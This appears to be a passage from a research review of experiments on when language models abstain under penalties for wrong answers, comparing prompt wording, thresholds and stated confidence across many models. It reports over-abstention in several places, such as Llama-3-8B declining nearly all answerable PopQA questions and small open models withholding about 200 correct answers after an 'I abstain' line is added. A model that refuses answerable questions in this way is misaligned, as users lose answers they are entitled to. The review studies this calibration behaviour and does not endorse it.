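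On GSM8K, the prompt let the models answer "I don't know" instead of a number. On the two multiple-choice tests, it added "I don't know" as a fifth option. When there was a penalty, the prompt listed the points for each outcome and told the models to maximise their expected reward. The models could reason step by step before answering, whereas those in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had to reply with a single digit.

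| Test and model | Questions | Abstention with no stated penalty | Abstention at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all eleven models | 1,319 | near 0% | near 0% |
| MedQA, all eleven models | 1,273 | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA, GPT-4o | 448 | 4.91% | 20.76% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 448 | 1.56% | 10.94% |

The models abstained just as rarely on GSM8K and MedQA at the penalties in between. They got roughly 4% to 15% of the GSM8K problems and 6% to 36% of the MedQA questions wrong, and these error rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

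The MedQA result is the most extreme in this literature. Eleven models answered 1,273 questions under five conditions, and none of the 70,015 replies was an abstention. A model with a 6% error rate would gain 0.64 points per question at λ = 5, lose 0.56 at λ = 25 and lose 5.06 at λ = 100. The paper reports that every model scored below zero from λ = 5, which cannot be right for a model with so few errors. At λ = 25 and above, all eleven would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

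GPQA is the exception, because several models abstained more there as the penalty rose. GPT-4o changed the most, declining 22 of the 448 questions when the prompt mentioned no points and 93 at λ = 100. DeepSeek-V3 went from 7 to 49. *Honesty over Accuracy* attributes this to difficulty, since the models got only 24% to 74% of these questions right and so had more reason to doubt their answers. These increases weaken any claim that models ignore penalties altogether. But GPT-4o still answered 79% of the questions under a rule that required 99% confidence, on a test where no model got more than 74% right.

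The researchers attribute these results to training. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives one point if it is right and none otherwise. This rewards guessing, as ordinary accuracy scoring does. On this account, thousands of training steps that favour answering outweigh a sentence in the prompt that states a penalty. This explanation is plausible, but the prompting study does not test it, because it compares finished models that differ in many other ways.

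### Two worked problems

The paper also prints two reasoning traces to show that models can either answer or abstain after recognising uncertainty. In the first, λ = 5 and the GSM8K problem is to find the combined salary of Adrien and Lylah after four years of increases. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem did not clearly give Lylah's increase, mentioned the possible five-point loss and wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then gave 99,076.92 as its final answer, which the researchers counted as wrong.

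In this trace, DeepSeek-V3 drafts an abstention and then drops it, but the trace is a poor example of a reckless guess. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, so she earned about $30,769. If both salaries rose by 40%, the total is $99,076.92, which is the answer DeepSeek-V3 gave. The problem is loosely worded, but this is a natural reading, and the answer key may be wrong.

In the second trace, with λ = 25, DeepSeek-R1 was given a word problem in which a family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times that number, and another has 12. Its reasoning included concerns about the wording and the 25-point penalty, and it then abstained. The total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40, so the model probably gave up an easy point. It did take the penalty into account, but on a question where it had little reason for doubt.

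### Models that are almost certain

A model that is almost certain of every answer should also keep answering as the penalty rises, and this objection holds for GSM8K. In RiskEval, nine of the ten models stated an average confidence of about 0.98 or more on these problems at high penalties. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.999, and 99.4% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Its continued answering on GSM8K is therefore not evidence that it ignores penalties. The near-zero abstention in *Honesty over Accuracy* may have the same explanation.

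It is less convincing for MedQA. The study did not ask the models for their confidence there, so they may have been very sure of their answers. But to justify answering every question at λ = 100, a model would need a credence of at least 0.99 in all 1,273 answers, which would be extreme overconfidence for a model that got a third of them wrong. A simpler explanation is that the models hardly considered the fifth option.

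The objection largely fails on the harder RiskEval tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' average stated confidence at high penalties ranged from 0.506 to 0.935. Only Qwen3-Next-Thinking's average was above the threshold for λ = 10, and none was above the 0.990 required at λ = 100. A model with an average below the threshold can still be confident enough to answer some questions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently was, but these models should have declined a large share of the test.

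GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA Diamond are the clearest case of a model that reports doubt and answers anyway. At penalties of 10 and above, its stated confidence averaged 0.675, close to its actual accuracy of about two-thirds. Yet its decisions matched its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions, which means it answered nearly all of them with confidence below the threshold. At that accuracy, it would lose about 2.7 points per question at λ = 10 and about 33 at λ = 100. Overconfidence, at least as measured by stated confidence, cannot account for those losses.

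### Whether stated confidence is the right measure

All the comparisons between decisions and confidence assume that models act on the confidence they state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true, since a model's decision to answer might fit its internal probability even when it doesn't fit its stated confidence. They had to rely on stated confidence because several of the models' providers restrict access to the underlying probabilities.

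Their own results include a case that supports this worry. On GSM8K at high penalties, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.811 but was right roughly 97% of the time. Its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 2.1% of questions, but answering only when that confidence cleared the threshold would have lowered its utility from 0.005 to 0.002. The model's decisions to answer fitted its real accuracy better than its stated confidence did.

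A model's stated confidence is also only loosely related to the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two. Both help predict abstention, so a decision to answer or abstain may conflict with the model's stated confidence but still fit its overall confidence.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what a model's stated confidence measures. The models first answered a question and rated their confidence. They had not been told that a second decision would follow. They were then shown their answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The experiment involved no penalty. Kumaran measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well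 it separated answers the model later kept from those it withdrew, both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In four models that did not reason at length, stated confidence predicted correctness weakly, scoring between 0.51 and 0.68. It predicted the models' later decisions better, by a median of 0.13 when they chose from ten verbal labels and 0.20 when they gave a number. Confidence calculated from the models' answer probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 for correctness, and the median gap was only 0.018. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness, on tests that included Humanity's Last Exam. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand behind its answer.

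This finding weakens part of RiskEval's case. If a stated confidence of 0.7 expresses readiness to commit rather than a 70% chance of being right, comparing it with a threshold of 0.909 will misjudge some decisions. Policy consistency, regret, and the claim that models can estimate when they are likely to be wrong but don't use the estimate when deciding whether to answer all depend on that comparison.

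Calculating the flat abstention rates and the large negative scores doesn't require asking a model for its confidence, so neither finding depends on it. Kumaran's result even makes the flat rates harder to excuse. If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, it should fall when the penalty for a wrong answer rises from one point to 100, but in RiskEval it stayed level.

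## The case that wording moves abstention more than the penalty does

A third reading of the evidence is that abstention varies a great deal between prompts, mostly because of how each prompt offers the option to abstain. On this view, one sentence that gives a model a phrase for declining can make it go from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing, while the number of points at stake makes little difference. That would help explain why published experiments, which used different prompts, disagree. It also fits the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B, which barely responded to a threshold until the researchers at Google DeepMind reworded the instruction.

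An experimenter can test whether wording affects abstention by keeping the scoring rule the same and changing the words around it. A model whose confidence in its answers stays the same should decline the same questions under both prompts.

### One added line

Moon ran the clearest test of this kind, on four families of small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The test used released checkpoints from three stages of each family's training, 12 in all. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The basic prompt gave the question and then the rule, as Kalai and colleagues worded it. A second prompt added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

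At t = 0.75, the added line raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered mean abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Changes in individual checkpoints ranged from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 2.4. The language model that graded the replies also counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided the question without saying so. The line therefore did more than make hidden abstentions visible.

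The line includes both a reply for abstaining and an instruction to write nothing else. Moon tried several other wordings at the same threshold, which help to separate the effects of the two.

| Prompt (t = 0.75 unless stated) | Mean abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain" (paraphrased) | 10% |
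| The rule as Kalai and colleagues wrote it | 20% |
| The rule as a 3-point penalty, with "I don't know" scoring 0 | 24% |
| The rule with all three scores, and "I don't know" as the reply below 75% | 35% |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if it does not know | 55% |
| The rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, so brevity alone does not explain the effect of the "I abstain" line. The four prompts that gave the model a phrase to say produced more abstention than the three that did not. The instruction with no threshold produced more than twice as much abstention as the 3-point penalty. The scoring rule still had some effect. The "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54% without the rule, and adding the rule at t = 0.5 raised it to 93%.

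### Near-blanket refusal

With the line in the prompt, the checkpoints abstained on almost every question. At a threshold of 0.5, they answered an average of 37 out of 500 questions and got about 31 right. When told never to abstain, they got about 47% right on average, or roughly 235, so with the line they withheld around 200 answers that would have been correct.

The checkpoints did much better on the questions they still answered than on the full set, so their refusals were not random. But they refused about as often at every threshold. For comparison, Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was true and converted the result into an estimated chance of being right. A program then gave the answer only if that estimate was above the threshold t. The conversion used correct answers from the same set of 500 questions, which favors the program in this comparison.

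| Threshold (t) | Abstention, "I abstain" line | Score | Abstention, program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 5 | 54% | 18 |
| 0.75 | 91% | 3 | 83% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 92% | −5 | 96% | 1 |

*Scores are points per hundred questions on the penalty scale, converted from Moon's figures.*

Refusing so often did the most harm at 0.5, where the program answered nearly half the questions. At 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, which was much closer to the program's choice. At 0.9, the checkpoints should have declined slightly more than they did, because only 81% of the answers they still gave were right. An experimenter who tested only the 0.75 threshold could easily conclude that the line had taught the models to follow the rule.

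Moon points out that a flat abstention rate could be consistent with the rule if a checkpoint's credence was below 0.5 on almost every question. This is plausible for the final version of OLMo 3, which declined 483 of the 500 questions and would have got only 32% of those right. But it also stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, so its credences could be that low only if its stated confidence was badly misleading.

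### Models with room to abstain more

A model that already declines 93% of questions at t = 0.5 has little room to decline more at 0.9, so this ceiling could hide a real response to the threshold. Moon also tested eight other open models, and four of them abstained much less when the prompt included the line.

| Model | Abstention at t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 66% | 66% |
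| Mistral-7B | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 39% | 41% | 39% |

Adding the line at t = 0.75 raised abstention by between 16 and 49 points in these models. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by at most 3.4 points, and in two of the four models abstention fell by 0.4 points. A ceiling effect cannot explain why the threshold changed abstention so little, since the models were still answering between a third and three-fifths of the questions. Abstention also did not rise with the threshold in the 12 main checkpoints when the prompt left out the line.

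The rate could also have stayed flat because the models were at least 90% sure of every answer they still gave. Moon's published scores count against this, at least for models with accurate credences. They imply that the four models got about 75% to 83% of their answers right at t = 0.75. Many of those answers must have had less than a 90% chance of being right, so the models should have withheld them at t = 0.9. Overconfidence does not explain the flat rate well either. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 87% to 97% of their answers, and if they had acted on those figures, they would have answered nearly every question rather than declining 39% to 66% of them.

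Moon's results are strong evidence that the added line affected abstention more than the threshold did in these models, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, with the same rule and no added line. Moon's results do not overturn that finding, but they mean that a high abstention rate under a stated rule is weak evidence that a model is following the rule.

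### Paying a model to abstain

Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on all 14,267 PopQA questions under different payoffs. Scheme A gives 1 point for a correct answer and a stated penalty for a wrong one, with no reward for abstaining. Scheme B adds a reward for replying "I don't know". The full method, I-CALM, keeps Scheme B's payoffs and adds five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In all three, the researchers ask the model for its confidence.

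If abstaining earns r points and an error loses λ, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p)λ is greater than r. The threshold for p is therefore (λ + r)/(1 + λ). The table gives this threshold for each version of Schemes A and B, and how often GPT-5 mini abstained.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold, no penalty | Abstention | Threshold, penalty of 1 | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
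| None (Scheme A) | 0 | 12.2% | 0.5 | 15.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 23.3% | 0.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 23.6% | 0.7 | 31.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 26.5% | 0.8 | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.3% | 0.9 | 35.2% |

Adding the smallest reward for abstaining, 0.2, raised abstention by 11 percentage points when there was no penalty and by 16 when there was. Increasing the reward to 0.8 added only 3 or 4 more. The one-point penalty raised abstention by 3 percentage points on its own and by 5 to 9 when the prompt also rewarded abstaining. Abstention also differed between prompts with the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, GPT-5 mini abstained on 26.3% of questions when the prompt offered only a reward and on 31.8% when it combined a smaller reward with a penalty.

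Extreme payoffs made the contrast larger. Starting from a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 1, the researchers raised the penalty to 100, which takes the threshold from 0.7 to 0.994. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, the same as before. When they raised the reward to 40 instead, the error rates they report imply that it answered about 43%. It should have answered none, because a correct answer earned only 1 point. (Their table gives 56% as the starting point for these comparisons, but that figure belongs to the version with the five principles.)

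They conclude that abstention is much more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The rule in Moon's experiment also rewards abstaining, but increasing the reward barely changed anything. Moon's explanation is that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than how large the reward is. The jump after the first row of the table, and the small changes below it, support this. The 40-point reward is an exception, but it is far outside the range that the other experiments used.

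Parts of the prompt unrelated to the payoffs also had large effects on abstention. With a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 1, adding the five principles raised abstention from 31% to 44%. Then removing the request for a confidence figure between 0 and 1 raised it to 75%. Removing all the payoffs while keeping everything else had a smaller effect than removing the confidence request, lowering abstention from 44% to 24%.

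### Permission to say "I don't know"

The most extreme refusal came from a baseline prompt that didn't mention points. Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" first if they truly didn't know the answer, and then to give a best guess.

| Model | PopQA questions answered, plain prompt | With the "I don't know" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29.0% |
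| Llama-3-8B | 96.3% | 0.2% |

Llama-3-8B went from answering almost every question to answering about 30 out of 14,267. Judging by its best guesses, it withheld more than 99% of the answers it would have got right. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it stopped answering entirely. GPT-5 mini also lost more than half of its correct answers on PopQA.

Llama-3-8B answered 44.7% of the PopQA questions under the full I-CALM prompt, which deducted a point for errors and rewarded abstaining. That was far more than it answered under the prompt with no penalty for errors. If the model had been declining questions because of the stakes, adding a penalty would not have had this effect. The prompts also differed in their principles and the request for confidence, so the comparison doesn't show which change raised the answer rate.

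These were ordinary factual questions with known answers, but the unusual reply format let a model say "I don't know" and still give its answer on the next line. Abstaining therefore withheld very little from the user, which may have encouraged models to abstain more than they would have if "I don't know" had ended the reply. This cannot fully explain Llama-3-8B's behavior, because the I-CALM prompt also asked for a best guess.

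### Questions with no right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared how penalties and instructions affect abstention on questions where abstaining was always correct. They took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and removed the correct answer from the ten options. Models could choose one of the nine wrong options or reply "ABSTAIN". Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points.

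They also tried three instructions. The first told the model only to maximise its expected score, the second to abstain if unsure, and the third to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Maximise score | If unsure | If none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.4% | 81.8% | 73.4% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
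| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.2% | 70.2% | 55.8% | 48.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 47.8% | 20.4% | 29.5% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.7% | 85.2% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 83.8% |

*Figures are abstention rates. The two penalty columns use the third instruction, and the three instruction columns use a penalty of 1.*

Quadrupling the penalty changed abstention by at most 1.5 points. Replacing the first instruction with the third raised it by 8 to 27 points. The second instruction had mixed effects and made GPT-4.1-mini abstain less.

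This comparison favours wording more than it should, for two reasons. First, the penalties were small next to the 4-point reward, so the confidence needed to justify answering rose only from 0.11 to 0.33. At every one of these penalties, a model that had worked out the answer and found it missing should abstain, and a model that was fairly sure of a wrong option should choose it. Second, the third instruction gave the model new information by warning it that none of the options might be right. Test-takers normally assume that one is, so it is sensible to abstain more after the warning.

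GPT-5-mini made this assumption in one reply. Asked for the sum of an infinite series, it correctly calculated about 1.582. The matching option, 1.581, had been removed, so it chose 1.618 as the closest. When the correct option is missing, a model should abstain even if it knows the answer, so the test measures willingness to reject a faulty question as well as caution about errors. Even with the third instruction, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the questions it had answered correctly in all three earlier runs with the right option present.

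### An added "Unknown" option

Just adding an extra option can also make models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions from the FLD and FOLIO datasets. The models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements, and the prompts mentioned no penalty.

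When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the questions and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4% of the FLD questions, although it had answered 61.9% of them correctly without that option. The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the new word nearly as often, within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

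The researchers argue that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining on questions they can answer. As evidence, they report that the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right when the option to abstain was removed. But guessing between true and false gives 50%, so if the models guessed whenever they couldn't answer, they could answer only about 32% of these questions. The models clearly abstained on some questions they could answer, but most of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps.

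In both datasets, "Unknown" is also the correct answer to some questions, those whose conclusion the statements neither prove nor disprove. The models chose it on 85.1% of these questions. When a model picks "Unknown" for a conclusion that is true, it may therefore be making a logical mistake rather than declining to answer. That would also explain why the models, when asked, nearly always said that the question was unanswerable rather than that they couldn't answer it. Answering "I don't know" to a factual question, such as where a person was born, doesn't imply that the question is unanswerable.

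The effect almost disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of these questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. On MedQA, the three models chose "Unknown" for between 0.6% and 2.5% of questions. The eleven models in *Honesty over Accuracy* never abstained on MedQA. Ling and colleagues' results make it more likely that this was at least partly because the models didn't take the fifth option into account, and not only because the penalty didn't affect their answers.

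## Whether models respond to the size of a penalty or only to its presence

The three readings first differ on what happens once a prompt already contains a scoring rule. A model may abstain more when the rule is added (a jump) and more again as the penalty rises (a slope). Only a slope shows that the size of the penalty matters, because any sentence that mentions abstaining could cause a jump.

An answerer that follows the threshold rule can show both a jump in abstention when a penalty is introduced and a slope as the penalty rises. The answerer with ten questions declines none without a penalty, three at t = 0.5 and seven at t = 0.9, so its jump is three questions and its slope is four. A model that shows a jump but no slope fits the rule only if almost none of its credences lie between 0.5 and 0.9.

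### The split in open models

Moon's prompts without the "I abstain" line work well for separating the effect of a penalty's size from the effect of its presence, because they include a condition with only the question. The table gives abstention rates on 500 questions for the final version of each model family and for all 12 checkpoints together.

| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
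|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |

The mean jump in abstention is 20 points. From 0.5 to 0.9, abstention falls by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.7 to 6.3), so the stricter rule made these models answer slightly more. In eight other open models, the jump ranged from 1 to 57 points, and the change from 0.5 to 0.9 ranged from −3 to +6 points.

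OLMo 3 should have abstained more. Its score at t = 0.75 implies that only about 56% of its answers were right, so many of them had less than a 75% chance of being right, and even more had less than a 90% chance.

The jump may not depend on the number in the rule. The rule begins with "Abstain if", which the plain question lacks. Moon's instruction to say "I don't know", which gave no threshold, produced more abstention on average than the rule did at any of these three thresholds.

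### The split in other experiments

In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models responded to the size of the penalty as well as to its presence. Four of the twelve increases in t started from t = 0, where the prompt forbids abstaining. Abstention rose in at least seven of the other eight.

The table uses scores that Moon reprints to extend the minimum abstention rates for t = 0.5 to the two stricter thresholds. These rates show roughly how steeply abstention rose with the threshold.

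| Model | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 | Minimum abstention, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 | 22% | 32% | 38% |

*Scores are points per hundred questions.*

The true abstention rates could be higher at any threshold, so the differences between columns are only a guide. But GPT-5 could have abstained on 30% of questions at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 only if it had taken the odd step of withholding about six right answers per hundred under the lenient rule (t = 0.5) and then giving them under the strict one. Gemini 3 Pro's scores, by contrast, show no sign that its abstention rate rose with the threshold.

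*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that abstention rose with the threshold when models were told to rate their confidence before comparing it with the threshold. But much of the abstention did not depend on the threshold's value. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have declined none.

Zong and colleagues found something closer to Moon's pattern in GPT-5 mini. The model abstained more under a one-point penalty, but raising the penalty to 100 points did not increase abstention further. RiskEval can measure only how abstention changes as the penalty rises, because all its prompts offer the option to abstain. Its flat curves are therefore compatible with a large jump in abstention before the lowest penalty.

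### Reversals behind a steady average

The abstention rate can stay steady while decisions on individual questions change, so Moon also tracked each of 1,000 questions across five thresholds (0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99) and counted those with an item-level reversal.

Reversals affected 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, with a mean of 13.5%. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had rates of 30% to 40%, and none of the other nine exceeded 8.6%.

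Part of that gap arises because the other models rarely abstained, so they had few abstentions to reverse. For a fairer comparison, the last column gives the share of questions that would show a reversal if a model declined at random, at its t = 0.75 rate, at all five thresholds. Five decisions contain no reversal only if the model answers up to some threshold and declines from there on, which is true of six of the 32 possible sequences.

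| Final version | Abstention at t = 0.75 | Questions with a reversal | Expected from random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 70% | 40.1% | 71% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 10% | 7.6% | 34% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 8.2% | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 2.5% | 18% |

All four models reversed less often than a random decider would, so their decisions depended on the question. OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 reversed about half as often as a random decider, and OLMo 2 about a seventh as often. By this measure, Tulu 3 was nearly as erratic as OLMo 3, although its raw reversal figure was a fifth of OLMo 3's.

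These reversals could occur because a model is close to evenly split between answering and abstaining, so that changing "75%" to "90%" in the prompt can change its decision in either direction. Random sampling of words did not cause them, because Moon always took the model's most probable next word, so the same prompt gives the same reply.

A smaller test suggests that OLMo 3 is often in this position. Moon drew five random replies to each of 100 questions, all at t = 0.75. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions, compared with 67% for SmolLM3, 79% for Tulu 3 and 82% for OLMo 2. If those five replies were treated as replies at five different thresholds, between 44% and 50% of OLMo 3's questions would show a reversal, slightly more than Moon found when the threshold did change.

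Finely balanced decisions are therefore enough to explain OLMo 3's reversals, but not the change in its average. Noise of this kind should tip about as many questions towards abstaining as towards answering, yet OLMo 3's abstention rate fell by 12 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

Experimenters can separate noise from the effect of the threshold by repeating each prompt. *Reproducing the experiments* lists two runs per question at every threshold for the four frontier models, so those data could show how often decisions differ between identical prompts. A reversal rate is hard to interpret without this baseline, particularly for models that sample their replies. DeepSeek, the only model that sampled its replies in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also had the most gradual shift from answering to abstaining.

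### Whether the threshold changes the belief

Moon's other explanation is that the stated threshold changes the model's credence. Its plausibility depends on which thresholds the reversal spans. A model that declines a question at 0.95 and answers it at 0.99 might have become only slightly more confident. If it declines at 0.5 and answers at 0.9, this explanation requires its credence to have risen from 0.5 or below to 0.9 or above.

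Mean abstention fell by 5.5 points between those two thresholds, so on average at least 5.5% of questions would have needed the larger change. A stricter rule seems unlikely to make a model that much surer of a short factual answer given without extended reasoning.

Average stated confidence stayed level in RiskEval, which is evidence against a general shift. But the average could hide changes on individual questions, and Wang and colleagues tested different models. A better test would record the model's confidence in the same answer at every threshold, then check whether it rises on the questions where the model reverses its decision.

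### What counts as an abstention

Suppose a model replies that several people held an office and that records differ, without naming anyone or saying "I don't know". Moon's main grader, a language model, would probably count this as an abstention. Moon's alternative is a fixed rule that counts a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "abstain".

At t = 0.75, without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies were abstentions according to both the grader and the rule, and another 7.7% were abstentions according to the grader only. Nearly all abstentions by Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 were of the second kind. The gap was widest for OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, a reasoning model, which abstained on 20% of questions according to the grader and 1% according to the rule. Moon did not resolve that difference.

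The choice also affects the share of reversals. Under the fixed rule, that share rose to between 32% and 54% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints but was at most 2.3% for the other nine. Some reversals in Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 may therefore come from replies that became slightly more or less evasive, without the model ever stating that it would abstain.

On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grader matched the final labels from blind hand-labelling 97.1% of the time, and the fixed rule matched them 83.8% of the time. On 60 replies where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 86.7% and 10%. The grader is the better guide to whether the user received an answer, but the fixed rule is more useful for finding out whether a model openly chose to abstain. The "I abstain" line in the prompt distorts the abstention rate more than any other wording, but it also makes the rate easiest to measure, because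 with that line the two methods disagreed on whether a reply was an abstention in only about 0.4% of cases.

Whether abstention rises with the penalty can also depend on how unfinished replies are counted. Moon tested OLMo 3 Think, which reasons before answering, on 100 questions and counted a reply as an abstention if it ran out of space before the reasoning ended. Abstention rose from 35% at t = 0.75 to 38% at t = 0.9, but unfinished replies rose from 17% to 22%, while the other abstentions fell from 18% to 16%. With only 100 questions, neither the overall rise nor the fall without unfinished replies is large enough to mean much.

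### How small a slope an experiment can detect

RiskEval used 128 questions at each penalty for two of its three tests. If a model abstains on 10% of questions, the standard error of that rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 128), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples of this size is almost 4 points, so a real rise of 5 points would often be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

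Wang and colleagues used the same questions at each penalty, so only the questions on which a model changes its decision add noise to the comparison. Small changes in the abstention rate are still hard to distinguish from chance. For example, if a model switches from answering to abstaining on seven questions when the penalty rises, and from abstaining to answering on two, its abstention rate goes up by 4 points. But if switches in either direction were equally likely, nine switches would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time.

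Slopes like those in the frontier models might also go undetected in a single model at this sample size. A rise from 24% to 32%, as in Grok 4's minimum rates, is only about one and a half standard errors with two separate samples of 128 questions. With all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the standard error of a rate near 20% is about 0.6 points, so the same rise would be clear.

The small samples in RiskEval could hide a weak response to the penalty, but not an adequate one. Ten models took the test at several penalties, so a shared upward trend in abstention should have been visible even if no single model's curve was reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, given the confidence the models stated, abstention should also have changed by far more than a few points.

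### Two designs compared

The most often contrasted experiments, those by Kalai and colleagues and those by Wang and colleagues, differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Kalai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt states | Threshold, and the reward for abstaining | Penalty only |
| Prompt with no rule | Yes | No |
| Questions | Factual recall | Mostly reasoning: academic, science and arithmetic problems |
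| Confidence requested | No | Yes, as a number |
| Reply named for abstaining | None | "ABSTAIN" |
| Penalties (λ) | 0, 1, 3 and 9 | 0 to 100 |
| Highest threshold (t) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Questions per setting | 4,326, each asked twice | 128, 128 and all of GPQA Diamond |
| Models | Four flagship models | Ten, many of them smaller and cheaper |

The range of penalties explains little, because RiskEval covers the whole range that Kalai and colleagues used, and Wang and colleagues report little change within that range either.

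The choice of models probably matters more. Moon gave four small open models the same prompts as Kalai and colleagues, with 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. All four abstained much more when the prompt stated a penalty. OLMo 3's abstention, for example, went from 20% with no rule to 88% at t = 0.75, and Tulu 3's from 4% to 24%. But between t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, abstention changed by only −1.5, +1.5, −3.0 and +1.5 points, and only Tulu 3's 3-point fall was clearly different from zero. Most of the frontier models, given the same wording and very similar questions, did abstain more as t rose. The difference in models helps explain why Moon's results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, but it may explain less about RiskEval, which included several commercial models much closer to the frontier.

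Moon also tested penalty wording on OLMo 3. The model answered 40% of questions at λ = 1, 42% at λ = 3 and 46% at λ = 4, so it answered slightly more often as the penalty rose, as it did when a stated threshold rose. Converting a penalty into a threshold therefore cannot be the only obstacle for this model. A more useful test would check whether a model that responds to a stated threshold still responds when the prompt gives only the penalty. The small check by Kalai and colleagues, which found similar performance with penalties, suggests that it would.

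Zong and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence figure lowered its abstention rate considerably. They used only one set of payoffs for this comparison, so it does not show whether the request changes how strongly abstention responds to the penalty. A request that makes a model answer more at every penalty would not by itself weaken that response, since it leaves more questions that the model could decline as the penalty rises.

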